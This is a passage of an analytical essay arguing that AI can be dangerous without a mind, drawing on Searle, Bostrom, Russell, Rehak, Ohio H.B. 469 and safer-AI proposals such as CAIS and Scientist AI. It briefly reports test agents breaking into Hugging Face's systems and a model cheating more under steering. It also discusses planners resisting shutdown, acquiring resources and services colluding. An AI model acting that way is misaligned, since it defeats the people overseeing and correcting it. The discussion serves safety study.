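Searle anticipated part of this. He asks why appropriate behaviour isn't enough, and grants that for many purposes it is. If a computer can fly planes, drive cars and win at chess, he writes, "who cares if it is totally nonconscious?" He answers that for people who fear a maliciously motivated superintelligence, the malice has to be real. He is right about people who fear malice, but Bostrom had written that his definition of superintelligence was "noncommittal regarding qualia", the felt qualities of experience. A note in his book adds that a machine could have true intentionality, whatever Searle thinks, but that the question seems irrelevant to the book's concerns. As MIRI observes, Searle mentions neither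 passage.

Searle's point about observers does not show that a machine without a mind is harmless either. Even if a car's control program computes only relative to us, as he claims, the electrical changes in its circuits are real by his own account, and so is the force on the brakes that they cause. If the car fails to stop, it hits the pedestrian whether or not anybody interprets its circuits as calculating something.

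Searle says Deep Blue did not literally beat Garry Kasparov at chess, because playing chess requires being conscious that you are playing, that you opened with a certain pawn and that a knight is threatening your queen. MIRI asks the reader to imagine being trapped on a giant board where Deep Blue controls a robotic knight that crushes the pieces it captures. Someone trapped there would care which squares the knight was likely to reach, not whether Deep Blue met the definition of a chess player.

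A participant in the discussion *Searle vs Bostrom* (2022) criticizes the step from computation to consciousness, noting that Searle supports it by comparing a spell-checking program with human thought. The comparison may show that a spell checker has no psychology, but it doesn't show that no computer could have one, or that a computer could not have goals in the sense Bostrom needs. The same participant quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who thinks that a system with our internal computational structure would share our minds but sets that belief aside when he discusses superintelligence. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone, because systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

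### Russell on the quality of decisions

Stuart Russell answered Brooks and others in the debate around Jaron Lanier's *The Myth Of AI*, a conversation on the website Edge. Russell had co-written the AI textbook that reworded Searle's two positions as hypotheses. He wrote that his main worry was "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". He counted a decision as high-quality if it had a high expected score on a utility function, a formula that ranks outcomes and that a human designer presumably supplies. The designer may get the formula wrong. If it leaves out some of the things the system can affect, the system will often push those things to extreme values.

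A small example shows why. Suppose a program divides 100 units of water a day between a farm's crops (c) and the stream beside it (s), so that c + s = 100, and let the utility function be the harvest, 2c. The best decision is c = 100 and s = 0, with a harvest of 200. The stream runs dry because the utility function leaves out s, not because of any hostility in the program. If the farmer adds the rule that s must be at least 30, the program chooses c = 70, and the harvest falls to 140. This protects the stream, but only because someone thought to include it. Russell doubts that anyone can write down everything people care about, and a better optimiser will find more of what they left out.

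MIRI's real-world example is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012, when faulty code in its automated system made millions of trading decisions. The program was narrow and, almost anyone would agree, had no mind, but the fault was expensive because the program was very good at executing trades.

Other replies to Searle in the same months made a similar argument. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, argues that Searle has things backwards, because the danger of AI lies in its behaviour. He notes that Google had put great effort into making its self-driving cars safe, though nobody thought the cars were malicious. He quotes Searle's remark that what matters is "the inner mental processes, not the external behavior". Searle was discussing how to build an artificial brain, and the remark is reasonable there. It is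 mistaken only when used to decide which machines to fear.

Floridi, whose book Searle had reviewed alongside Bostrom's, agreed with Searle that digital systems cannot think. But in a letter to The New York Review of Books, he called whether they can think the wrong question, since machines "no cleverer than a toaster" were outperforming people at more and more tasks. He wrote that the pressing problem was what our surroundings increasingly allow these machines to do. In his published reply, Searle defended his view that information depends on conscious minds but did not address this point.

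### What Bostrom needs in place of a mind

Even if a machine does not need consciousness to be dangerous, that does not prove Bostrom right. Russell also claims that any sufficiently capable system will try to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both help it complete its task. This premise links capability to something like a drive for survival, and it is open to challenge.

Deep Blue played superb chess but never did anything to protect its power supply, because its search covered only chess positions. To work out that staying switched on would help, a system must represent its own operation, the people who might stop it and the means of preventing them. Russell's premise is therefore plausible only for a system that is broad as well as capable, and that carries out its plans or gets somebody to do so. MIRI describes Bostrom's AGI as such a system, a Deep Blue with expertise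 over arrangements of physical things in general. Brooks's doubts about breadth apply to a premise that Bostrom uses, but Searle's doubts about consciousness do not.

The psychologist Steven Pinker made a different objection on Edge. He wrote that being smart "is not the same as wanting something", so there is no reason to expect an intelligent machine to want to depose its masters. He blamed the fear on people who read the psychology of ambitious males into intelligence. MIRI accepts that intelligence and final goals are separate, but replies that plans for very different goals can share their early steps. Bostrom's example is a machine that only wants to calculate the decimals of pi, which would often have reason to gather more computers and to remove anything that might interrupt it.

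How often a machine would have reason to acquire more resources depends on its goal. A machine that has to calculate ten digits and stop gains little from a second computer. Bostrom says "in many situations", and his argument is strongest for goals that a machine could always achieve a little better with more resources.

### Where the responsibility lies

Searle has a more modest claim available. In a passage that Ned O'Gorman quotes in *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), for The Hedgehog Review, he finds it easy to imagine robots that "a conscious mind" has programmed to kill every human they recognise. What he denies is that computers would do it out of their own beliefs and desires. Perhaps he meant mainly that the blame for a killer robot belongs to whoever programmed it:

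1. Only a being with a mind can be responsible for harm.
2. Computers have no minds.
3. Somebody is responsible whenever a computer does harm.
4. So people are responsible for the harm that computers do.

The premise that links mind to responsibility is a good one, since courts try drunk drivers and not their cars. The claim that somebody is always responsible is weaker, because harm can follow even when everyone took reasonable care. Still, the conclusion is hard to dispute as a rule for companies that build powerful systems, and it stops them from blaming the machine.

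Searle's claim that people are responsible does not show that we are safe. He would also need to show that responsible people foresee the harm and prevent it. The managers of Knight Capital had a strong financial reason to do so, but they failed to prevent a $440 million loss. Hibbard adds that people who use superintelligent machines to compete with one another will be careless about the dangers.

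Peter Levine, a scholar of civic life, does draw the comforting conclusion in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*. He compares the danger of computers to that of carbon-burning fires and nuclear reactions, which people can misuse. He thinks the best computers are no more likely than tables and chairs to rise up against us, because they want nothing. He says that an animal's nervous system both performs functions that algorithms can model, such as storing data and controlling the feet and the heart, and generates consciousness, and that machines do only the first.

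But controlling feet is one of the things machines do. A machine that performs Levine's first task can walk into someone, which a table cannot. His comparison with fire also weakens his argument, because a fire can spread beyond the hearth without wishing to. And when he says that computers will not object if we rewrite their instructions to keep ourselves in charge, he means that they will not feel any objection. If Russell is right, a capable planner could resist the change simply because its present task would go worse afterwards.

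Floridi shifted the emphasis to people, but this was not reassuring. His later article is titled *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L. (Humanity At Large), not HAL*. O'Gorman also thinks the greater danger is already here. He writes that we often behave as though computers had beliefs and desires, and that we ascribe human agency to them. Searle's insistence that computers have no minds therefore has a practical use, because a patient who thinks the hospital's software cares about her may trust it too much, and a manager may treat the software as the one who made the decision.

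### Real autonomy

Searle also says that computers have no autonomy, and there is a respectable sense of the word in which this could be true:

1. A being is fully autonomous only if its goals are its own.
2. Its goals are its own only if it consciously cares about them.
3. Computers are not conscious.
4. So computers are not fully autonomous.

On this view, a driverless car has no more autonomy than an alarm clock, since people set the goals of both. The link between owning a goal and consciously caring about it is contested in moral philosophy, though many people will find it intuitive. It matters for whether we could wrong a machine by switching it off, or reasonably resent it. MIRI makes the related observation that if we learned an AGI was conscious, the one obvious difference would be that its welfare would then count morally. Safety is a separate question, just as people can decide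 how to stay safe around bears without settling whether bears are conscious.

To conclude from his argument that AI is safe, Searle would need the premise that only a fully autonomous being can escape human control. That premise is false, because fires, floods and trading programs can all escape human control.

A third repair says that competence requires consciousness. If nothing could plan flexibly over long periods without being conscious, and computers could never be conscious, then no computer could carry out the plans that Bostrom fears. MIRI concedes that we may not be able to rule out the first premise, because we don't know what problem consciousness evolved to solve. Of the three repairs, only this one would establish Searle's original conclusion, but it is hard for him to use, because he needed the Chinese room to give perfect answers without understanding and allowed that computers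 can drive and fly without consciousness. In *What your computer still can't know*, the philosopher Ahti-Veikko Pietarinen defends the review against a critic and appeals to a limit on what Turing machines, the mathematical model of a digital computer, can compute. Such a limit could in principle restrict what a machine does, if it applied to the skills that matter for harm.

Searle's reassurance overlooks what machines can do without consciousness, as his own comparison with the heart shows. A computer model of a heart does not pump blood, he says, but an artificial heart does, although it contains no muscle. An artificial brain would likewise have to duplicate the brain's power to cause consciousness, not merely model it. But steering is also a causal power, and an autopilot steers a real aircraft without a pilot's awareness, just as an artificial heart pumps blood without muscle. His argument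 also gives no reassurance about a conscious artificial brain, which he still thought possible, because its motives would be real.

New Savanna's blogger is unimpressed by the argument about observers and thinks the open question is how much of our biochemistry a brain needs. If it needs a great deal, machines will only ever have "artificial cleverness", some of it remarkable. That may still be enough to cause harm.

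### Whether agency needs consciousness

Searle died in September 2025, but the dispute continues. Quillette's *Do Androids Dream?* (2025) uses intentionality and the Chinese room to distinguish AI's computation from human thought. Someone could accept this claim about thought and still believe that AI systems act.

Much recent work on agents, such as *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), defines agency by adaptation and leaves consciousness out. A Searlean can object that such definitions change the subject. The objection has some force for moral questions, because a being that cares may deserve very different treatment from one that only adapts. But adaptation is what matters for safety, because a system that finds another route when its first is blocked is harder to stop.

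The best recent case for a link between consciousness and capability is the speculation by Chandaria and colleagues that the features many theories associate with consciousness also make a system more flexible. If this is right, the machines most able to make and revise long plans would also be the most likely to be conscious, and Searle could no longer reassure us by taking for granted that their motives were unreal.

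Someone who thinks capable planning requires consciousness can still maintain, as Searle did, that computation never produces consciousness. Computers' planning ability should then have a limit, which people can look for. Each new skill a language model acquires makes it harder to hold both that the skill requires consciousness and that the model has none.

The two senses of "motivation" can be separated in practice. When Sofroniew and colleagues amplified a desperation signal in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model cheated more. This reflected a change of motivation in the steering sense, and the researchers could measure it. An engineer who wants less cheating can work on the signal without knowing whether the model felt desperate.

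In July 2026, AI agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, described the break-in in a report that August. It happened whether or not the agents have minds.

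## Scholarly and official definitions that put the three pairs together

Brooks and Searle argued that AI poses no danger because it has no mind, and a critic can ask which premise connects the two claims. A definition that combines the properties is harder to challenge. If a writer defines general AI as AI that is broad, conscious and has goals of its own, then general AI without consciousness is a contradiction in terms, and nobody has to defend the link between breadth and the other two properties. Writers can define words as they like, but this kind of definition causes problems when they use it to sort real systems into two classes, because a system may have some of the listed properties without the others.

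Reference works give strong AI several meanings, including AGI, superintelligence and machine consciousness. One popular definition equates weak AI with narrow AI and describes it as a system that implements a limited part of the mind. This is nearly the opposite of Searle's definition of weak AI, which doesn't attribute any part of a mind to the computer.

The cognitive scientist Antonio Lieto stays closer to Searle in *Cognitive Design for Artificial Minds* (2021). He argues that researchers can learn about the mind from artificial models of it without pretending that the models are real minds. That is weak AI in Searle's sense, and it need not be narrow, since a program could do thousands of different tasks and still be only a model of the mind.

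### Weak AI as a mere tool

Rainer Rehak, a researcher at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, has defined the terms in three papers. *The Language Labyrinth* (Rehak 2021) equates strong AI with AGI and describes it as truly human-like, with perception, agency, consciousness, intentions and maybe emotions. It equates weak AI with narrow AI, which does very specific tasks in narrow contexts. Rehak writes that questions of agency or consciousness do not arise for these systems, which are "merely tools, although potentially very powerful tools".

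His later definitions are similar. Rehak (2023) writes in *Artificial Intelligence for Real Sustainability* that weak AI "cannot change domains or set its own goals; it is a tool". Strong AI could act independently, might be conscious and might have its own goals, and would then have to take responsibility for what it did. Rehak (2025) writes in *AI Narrative Breakdown* that people who use the terms AGI and strong AI have in mind a system with creativity, motivation, consciousness and emotions. Both papers put every existing AI system, including large language models, in the narrow class.

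Rehak wrote all three papers against careless talk about AI. He worries that officials who hear that a system "understands" or "decides" will let it award social benefits or judge court cases, and that companies will be eager to sell it to them. He cites a 2018 crash in California, where a Tesla drove into a parked police car because the driver had switched on "autopilot" and wasn't watching the road. He thinks very few people would have expected the car to drive itself if Tesla had named the feature "assisted driving". He proposes plainer vocabulary, such as "detection" for "recognition" and "changing configuration" for "learning", and would discard "agency" and "autonomy" entirely. He also coined "Zeitgeist AI" for the habit of using "AI" to mean almost anything digital.

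His warnings about words like "autopilot" are sound, but the claim that questions of consciousness do not arise for narrow systems doesn't fit the history of the subject. Searle and the supporters of strong AI argued over whether Schank's story program, a narrow system, understood stories. Biologists ask a similar question about bees, which have a far smaller repertoire than people.

Rehak's account of strong AI also goes further than Kurzweil's, to which he refers readers for a popular version. Kurzweil left open whether a machine that talked like a person would be conscious. Rehak's mixture is closer to that of Pennachin and Goertzel, who in 2007 described AGI as having thoughts, worries and feelings of its own.

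### A broad language model that acts

A language model that operates a computer, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet can, might fill in a form, correct a bug in a program and look up train times, carrying out the steps itself. If it has no mind, it fits neither of the categories that Rehak describes in 2021. His strong AI has consciousness and intentions, which this system lacks. His weak AI can't change domains, but this system does so whenever its user asks for something new.

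Rehak's example of narrowness in *AI Narrative Breakdown* raises the same difficulty. He describes a program that runs the air conditioning in data centres economically but couldn't put together a music playlist. A language model isn't confined to one of these tasks, since it can suggest a playlist and also write code for a cooling system, though it may do either badly.

Rehak has a reply, because he also rejects the label "general purpose" for language models. He grants that they always answer, whatever the question, but says it takes a lot of knowledge of the context to tell whether the answer is useful. Some answers have been catastrophic, he says, citing an American eating disorder helpline that withdrew a chatbot after it gave harmful advice. This is a good reason not to rely on such systems unsupervised, but it concerns capability, and a system that does many kinds of task badly is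 still general. Rehak could count only the tasks where nobody needs to check the system's answers. Language models would then be narrower, though the sentence about being unable to change domains would still not describe them.

Another possible defence is that a language model has only one task, predicting the next word. Rehak describes the mechanism this way and argues that the meaning of the words cannot matter to the system. Even if he is right about meaning, this is a poor way to count tasks. By the same method, a secretary who types letters, contracts and train bookings has only one task, pressing keys. For most purposes, including deciding where a system could do damage, it's more useful to count the kinds of problem it handles.

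Calling such a system a tool can mislead people in the opposite direction from "autopilot", which led a driver to think that the car would do everything. An official who hears "merely a tool" may think that a program does nothing until somebody acts on its output, and so leave it running overnight with access to the payment system. Rehak wouldn't draw that conclusion, since he writes that people must keep the complexity and controllability of these systems in view, but the label makes it easy to draw.

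His main argument, which doesn't depend on the definitions, is that talk of AI agents diverts attention from the organisations that build or buy AI systems and deploy them for their own purposes. Suppose a company connects a language model to its customer records and the model deletes them. The company chose the model, gave it access and set the task, so we can hold the company to account without deciding whether the model is narrow or general, or whether it has a mind.

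### Pursuing a goal and choosing one

Rehak calls weak AI a tool because it can't set its own goals. Karnofsky's tool differs from an agent in another way, since it leaves the acting to a person. Three imaginary machines show the difference:

- A camera system marks the dirty parts of a floor on a screen, and a cleaner decides what to do.
- A robot finds the dirty parts and cleans them, because its owner has told it to keep the floor clean.
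- A robot loses interest in floors and takes up gardening.

Karnofsky's distinction makes the camera system a tool and the cleaning robot an agent, while Rehak's makes both of them tools and the gardener an agent. Rehak ends *The Language Labyrinth* by remarking that a chess computer will never get up and change its profession. That is true, but it is no reason to think that a computer won't do its assigned job in a harmful way. Russell worried that an AI system would do very well at a goal that people had specified badly. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were also doing a task that people had given them, as part of a test.

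Rehak acknowledges that systems pursue goals in the weaker sense. He writes in 2025 that people fix the goals and rules of an "autonomous" system from outside, and that it then "dynamically pursues the given tasks". That phrase describes the cleaning robot well. But without the words "agency" and "autonomy", it is hard to say briefly what the robot has that the camera system lacks, because "automated", the word Rehak prefers, covers both.

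The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence dealt with this point more carefully in *A definition of AI* (2018), which it published under its own responsibility and not as the Commission's official position. Under the heading "Goal-directed AI", the group describes current AI systems as goal-directed because they receive a goal from a human being and use some technique to achieve it. It adds that they don't define their own goals, though some have more freedom than others to decide how to reach them. The group's running example is a machine that photographs a floor, works out whether it is dirty and switches on a vacuum cleaner if it is. Rehak, who agrees with the group about what such a machine does, would call it a tool, while Karnofsky would call it an agent.

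The group was less careful with the other two pairs. Under the heading "Narrow (or weak) and general (or strong) AI", it defines a general system as one that can perform most activities that humans can do, and a narrow system as one that can perform one or a few specific tasks. These definitions concern only breadth. The group then says that researchers used "weak" and "strong" in the early days of AI, as if only the terminology had changed. But Searle introduced his pair a quarter of a century after the field got its name, and he used it for positions about the mind.

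A sentence later, the group returns to the mind, saying that researchers who want to build general AI still have to work out how to give a machine common sense, self-awareness and a way to decide what its purpose is. Strictly, this is a claim about what breadth requires, not part of the definition. It adds two premises, that breadth requires a mind and that breadth requires goals.

Whether breadth requires self-awareness depends on what "self-awareness" means. A system that does many jobs probably needs to keep track of its own state and limits to tell which jobs it can do. The group lists self-awareness among "capabilities", so it may have meant only this. If it meant that the system must have experiences, the claim needs an argument, and the group doesn't give one.

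It is also unclear why a general system should have to define its own purpose. Some human activities, such as founding a company or planning a research programme, do require deciding what to aim at. But people can also set goals for others without having those goals themselves. A consultant can draw up a hospital's five-year strategy just for the fee, and a machine could do the same work without adopting the hospital's aims.

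Even on breadth, the group's definitions leave a gap between "one or few specific tasks" and "most activities that humans can do". The gap mattered little in 2018, when the group counted every deployed system as narrow. Now a language model that translates, writes programs and explains tax rules falls into it, because it does far more than a few tasks but can't cook, nurse a patient or repair a roof.

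### Official wording that separates autonomy from generality

Later official texts, such as the EU's AI Act of 2024, are clearer. The Act defines an AI system partly by autonomy: it works "with varying levels of autonomy", which the preamble explains as some independence from human involvement. It defines a general-purpose AI model by breadth, as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Neither definition mentions consciousness or self-awareness. Because the Act treats autonomy and generality separately, lawyers can describe a driverless car as highly autonomous without calling it general, and a question-answering model as general without supposing that it acts alone. The word "competently" makes capability part of the second definition, so a model that attempted many tasks but failed at them wouldn't qualify.

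The first International AI Safety Report, which an international panel of experts published in January 2025, also defines general-purpose AI by the variety of tasks it can do. It defines agents as general-purpose AI that can make plans to achieve goals and act on them with little or no human oversight. Under these definitions, a chatbot can be general without being an agent, but a robot vacuum cleaner can't be an agent, however independently it works, because it isn't general. Limiting agents to general-purpose AI suits a report on that subject, but would cause confusion if taken as a definition of agents in general. Anthony Aguirre's scheme avoids this by treating autonomy, generality and intelligence as separate properties.

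The table shows which properties each text includes in its terms. A dash means that the definition leaves the property out.

| Text | Term | Mind | Breadth | Goal pursuit | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehak, 2021 | Weak or narrow | Question does not arise | Very specific tasks | "Merely tools" | Can be very powerful |
| Rehak, 2021 | Strong or general | Consciousness, maybe emotions | Human-like | Agency and intentions | Human-like |
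| Rehak, 2023 | Weak or narrow | – | Cannot change domains | Cannot set its own goals | – |
| Rehak, 2023 | Strong or general | Perhaps consciousness | General and flexible | Perhaps its own goals | – |
| Rehak, 2025 | Weak or narrow | – | One task area | – | Useful only in that area |
| Rehak, 2025 | Strong or general | Consciousness and emotions | Universal | Motivation | Superhuman in some versions |
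| High-Level Expert Group | Narrow or weak | – | One or a few tasks | – | – |
| High-Level Expert Group | General or strong | Self-awareness, as a requirement | Most human activities | Defining its own purpose, as a requirement | – |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose model | – | Wide range of distinct tasks | – | Competent at those tasks |

Every definition includes breadth. Mind and goal pursuit appear mostly in the rows for strong AI, where authors were describing something that didn't exist and could give it as many human traits as they liked. The rows for weak AI contain little about the mind, so readers infer what narrow systems lack from what general ones have. For example, the 2023 paper describes strong AI as perhaps conscious, which may lead a reader to conclude that weak AI is certainly not conscious.

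### An Ohio bill that starts from the mind

Rehak and the expert group started with breadth and then added the mind, whereas some American legislators have started with the mind. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, which Representative Thad Claggett introduced in September 2025, would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes under the laws of this state". No AI system could become a legal person, and no one bound by the law could consider it to have "consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits of living beings". The bill does not define sentience, consciousness or self-awareness. It covers any software or machine that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions, whether or not people call it AGI or superintelligence, so a system's breadth would not affect its status.

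The bill is part of a wider movement. In The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), Tony Rost counts at least nine states that have introduced or passed laws denying AI consciousness, legal personhood or moral status. Idaho passed one in 2022, and Oklahoma's House approved another by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. A bill in the Missouri House contains almost the same declaration as Ohio's. In Washington, a legislator proposed denying legal status to AI, the weather, atmospheric gases and astronomical objects after voters in one city gave legal rights to a river.

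Supporters give a religious reason and a practical one. Claggett told News From The States that human beings, unlike any synthetic intelligence, bear the image of God. He also wants courts to find that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind". Cody Maynard, the sponsor of Oklahoma's bill, shares the practical worry. In Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026), he calls AI "a man-made tool" that should have no more rights than a hammer, and fears that a company might blame a self-driving car for a crash. By "tool" Maynard means something that is not a person, so a self-driving car is a tool in his sense even though it is an agent in Karnofsky's.

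Does a rule about who pays for harm need a declaration about minds? An argument that connects them might run as follows:

1. AI systems are not sentient.
2. Only a sentient being can be liable for harm.
3. So AI systems cannot be liable for harm.
4. If an AI system cannot be liable, the people behind it must be.

The second premise is false as a statement about the law. Companies aren't sentient, yet courts hold them liable, and the bill itself counts any entity with legal personhood as a person, except AI systems. Sentience doesn't bring liability either. Dogs feel pain, but when a dog bites a visitor, its owner is liable. The bill's drafters never state this premise, but Strohacker (2025) comes close in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, the official summary for legislators. He reports that the bill declares AI systems nonsentient, then writes that "as such" they may not become persons, spouses,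 company officers or owners of property.

The bill's text doesn't need that "as such". Someone who deleted the declaration of nonsentience would find that the definition of "person" still excludes AI systems, and that separate clauses still stop them from marrying, running companies and owning property. The same holds for the rules on responsibility:

- The owner or user who directed or employed an AI system is responsible for the harm it causes, directly or indirectly.
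- Developers and manufacturers may be liable if a defect in design, construction or instructions causes the harm.
- Owners must supervise any system whose outputs could affect people's welfare, property or public safety.
- An AI system cannot itself bear liability, and any attempt to make it do so is void.
- Labelling a system "aligned" or "ethically trained" does not by itself reduce anyone's liability.
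- Owners and developers must report incidents that involve death, serious injury or major damage to property.

None of these clauses mentions sentience. The duty to supervise depends on what a system's outputs could affect, and the clause on harm covers a system's "operation, output, or recommendation", so it applies to systems that advise as well as systems that act.

The best case for the declaration is that some wrongs depend on what somebody knew or intended. Suppose a sales chatbot tells customers that a product is safe, but company files that the chatbot can search show that it isn't. The company might argue that no employee knew what the chatbot was saying, and that any knowledge was the chatbot's. The declaration would prevent the company from ascribing knowledge to the chatbot, if knowledge counts as one of the "similar traits of living beings", but then nobody would count as having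 known. A clause that treats what the chatbot tells customers as the company's own statement would serve them better.

Because the declaration applies "for all purposes", it would also settle in advance whether Ohio law could ever protect an AI system from mistreatment. Whether the system can feel anything matters to that question, but not to who should pay when the system injures someone. Rost objects that a law that gets the science wrong would look the same as one that gets it right, and neither would have a built-in way to correct errors. He suggests that Oklahoma's ban on AI personhood could expire after ten years unless legislators renewed it. Ohio could put such a limit on its declaration alone, and its liability rules would continue unchanged after the declaration lapsed.

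The bill has made little progress. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page lists three committee hearings in October and November 2025, at which the Alliance for Secure AI spoke for the bill and the technology industry group TechNet spoke against it. In April 2026 it was still in committee with its original text, according to the House. News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* reported that late in the session, with a mid-December deadline approaching, Claggett, who also chairs the committee, said none of its eight AI bills was ready for a vote.

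California law addresses the worry that people will avoid responsibility by blaming machines, and it does so without mentioning minds. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that it "autonomously caused the harm". The governor signed the measure in October 2025, according to *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's office. Its definition of AI resembles the EU's and refers to a system that "varies in its level of autonomy". Maynard's car company could therefore not escape liability by blaming the car, however independently it drove.

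Autonomy does make responsibility harder to assign. A person who gives an agent a harmless task may not foresee the steps it will take, and the California section lets defendants offer evidence about foreseeability and causation. Ohio's drafters seem to have noticed the problem, since they define "emergent properties" as unanticipated behaviours that nobody specifically programmed, but Strohacker points out that the term appears nowhere else in the bill.

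## Proposals for safer AI since 2019: which property each one removes

The Ohio bill and the California law concern who pays after an AI system does harm. Other proposals aim to prevent the harm by leaving out or limiting one of the properties that would make a powerful system hard to control. They differ on which property to choose, but none relies on AI having no mind.

### Bounded services that are broad together

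Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposes an alternative to the usual picture of advanced AI as a single agent with one overall aim. It describes a collection of "comprehensive AI services" that together could do almost any task people want done. Bostrom had doubted that people could get by with a separate narrow program for every job, and Drexler's answer is to automate making those programs.

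Sotala (2020) quotes a summary of the proposal in which a service is "bounded", meaning that its results, resources and running time are all limited. For example, a program that translates a contract into French produces a text, using a fixed amount of computing for a few seconds. It may need to know a lot about law, engineering and history to translate well. This is allowed because the limit is on the job, so a service can have broad knowledge and still do only one thing.

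Breadth comes from the collection of services, which includes services that develop new ones. If a hospital wants a program to read a new kind of scan and none exists, some services gather examples, others train a program on them, and others test it. The hospital then has a new bounded service. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, slides for a January 2019 workshop, Drexler (2019) equates automated service development with general intelligence and says that the "C" for "comprehensive" plays the same role as the "G" in AGI. AI research is also a set of tasks, so AI could speed up its own development without any program rewriting itself.

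The services can act on their own. Drexler calls agents "a class of service-providing products", and the definition that Sotala quotes covers agents that learn from rewards over tasks with a definite end. A robot that fetches one parcel and stops is therefore a service, although Karnofsky would call it an agent. The proposal removes the open-ended goal, and a system whose job ends when the parcel arrives has little use for more money or computers.

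The usual worry is that a set of bounded services may behave like an unbounded agent. A shop might use one service to forecast demand, another to set prices, a third to write advertisements and a fourth to retrain the others whenever profits fall. Each service has a limited job, but the combination keeps pursuing profit. If a regulator blocks a price rise, it may make up the loss with more misleading advertisements. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, the whole system is an agent because it adapts when its actions have different effects.

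Drexler says the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour need further study, but he gives reasons for thinking the problem manageable. Competing services need not form a system with a single aim, much as the firms in a market don't. He considers collusion fragile and easy to disrupt, for example by giving the systems different training, separate roles and no memory of earlier exchanges. He grants that a collection of services may drift towards acquiring resources, but he calls this a tropism, like a plant's growth towards light, and distinguishes it from having a will.

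The distinction between drifting toward an outcome and wanting it matters for safety only if the drift is easier to stop. A vine can crack a wall without wanting to, but it won't work out how to get around the gardener. The shop's services might work out how to get around the people trying to stop them, because the service that does the retraining looks for whatever raises profits.

Drexler expected people to build broad capabilities by combining focused components, whereas a single language model now translates, summarises and writes code. A company can still offer that model as a translation service, but the limits then come from its instructions and from what the company connects it to. Someone who gets past those limits has access to a general system. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that limits on resources also need enforcing from outside the system.

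### Scientist AI: broad understanding without a goal

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a single broad system with its goals removed. This "Scientist AI" would explain the world and answer questions about it without trying to change it.

The proposal divides agency into three "pillars", each a matter of degree:

- Affordances are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome has almost none, however intelligent.
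- Goal-directedness is a preference for some outcomes over others.
- Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it.

Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI system needs intelligence, affordances (ways to act on the world) and goal-directedness to pose the dangers of lost control, so removing any one of the three should prevent most of those dangers. They propose removing goal-directedness and also minimizing affordances, because agency comes in degrees and the first measure may be incomplete.

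On their account, a program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs prefers neither answer if it has learned only to match its probabilities to the evidence. If its makers count a missed cat as twice as bad as a missed dog, it has a preference that doesn't come from the photographs alone. By the same standard, a language model that has learned only to predict text has no goal, but developers usually give it one afterwards by training it on people's ratings of its answers.

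Scientist AI has two parts. A world model proposes theories about what causes what, and weighs them against the data. An inference machine then takes a question X and a possible answer Y and returns the probability that Y is correct. It carries nothing over from one question to the next. The paper describes the calculation in words, which come to roughly this:

P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D), summed over all theories T

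P(T | D) is proportional to P(D | T) × 2^(−L(T))

D is the data, and L(T) is the number of bits it takes to write theory T down. A theory gets more weight the better it fits the data and the shorter it is. Suppose the question is whether a new drug will damage the liver, and two theories fit the data equally well and no others fit. Theory A takes 10 bits and gives a probability of 90%. Theory B takes 12 bits and gives 10%. A is two bits shorter, so it gets four times the weight, 0.8 against 0.2. The answer is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10%, or 74%. Ordinary training might have produced a model that used only one of the theories and reported 90% or 10% with too much confidence.

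This keeps goals out because each question has a single correct probability, given the data and the way of weighing theories, so a perfect system cannot choose an answer for its effects. However, a forecast that a candidate will win can change how people vote, which could let a system make its own forecasts come true. Bengio and colleagues would therefore ask about an imagined world in which the system does not exist, or its answers affect nobody. The same remedy would have a route-finder predict how long the motorway takes without considering how drivers will react to the advice.

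The system also separates what people say from what is true. When a company says its drug is safe, the system treats the statement as a fact about the company and the drug's actual safety as a hidden cause it has to infer. A model that has learned to continue human text can easily confuse the two, because people lie and make mistakes.

A real Scientist AI would be a neural network that only approximates the correct probabilities, which leaves some room for unwanted behaviour. Bengio and colleagues respond that more computing power would bring it closer to the single correct answer and so make it safer, while current AI systems seem to become more prone to deception as developers train them with more computing power. They concede that researchers have tried the methods for generating theories only in specialised areas, with theories short enough for small networks to write, and haven't yet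 shown that they scale up.

A user could also turn the system into an agent with a loop like the one Tallinn described to Karnofsky, by repeatedly asking it for the next step and carrying out the answer. The proposed defence is a second copy of Scientist AI that estimates the probability of harm from each answer and blocks the answer if that probability is above a set limit. This helps only if the user cannot remove the second copy. Owners also have the incentive Gwern described to make the system an agent, since a system that acts is worth more to them. Bengio and colleagues say technical measures will not be enough without laws and international agreements.

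### Narrow agents in the same proposal

Bengio and colleagues also accept systems that pursue goals, provided they are narrow. A developer can train such a system on limited data for one task, or distil it from a general model by training a smaller model on the larger one's outputs. The paper's examples are self-driving cars and a robotic apparatus for discovering drugs. These systems get their safety from having little knowledge and few available actions outside their field.

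Bengio and colleagues treat narrowness as a limit on intelligence, though a narrow system can be extremely skilled at its one task. They are also more cautious about narrow agents than about Scientist AI. They say that narrowness cannot eliminate the risk entirely, that narrow agents "might be operated safely" if the remaining risk is small enough, and that several of them could collude. They suggest using Scientist AI to check what a narrow agent is about to do. A laboratory could therefore use both designs, with different reasons for trusting each.

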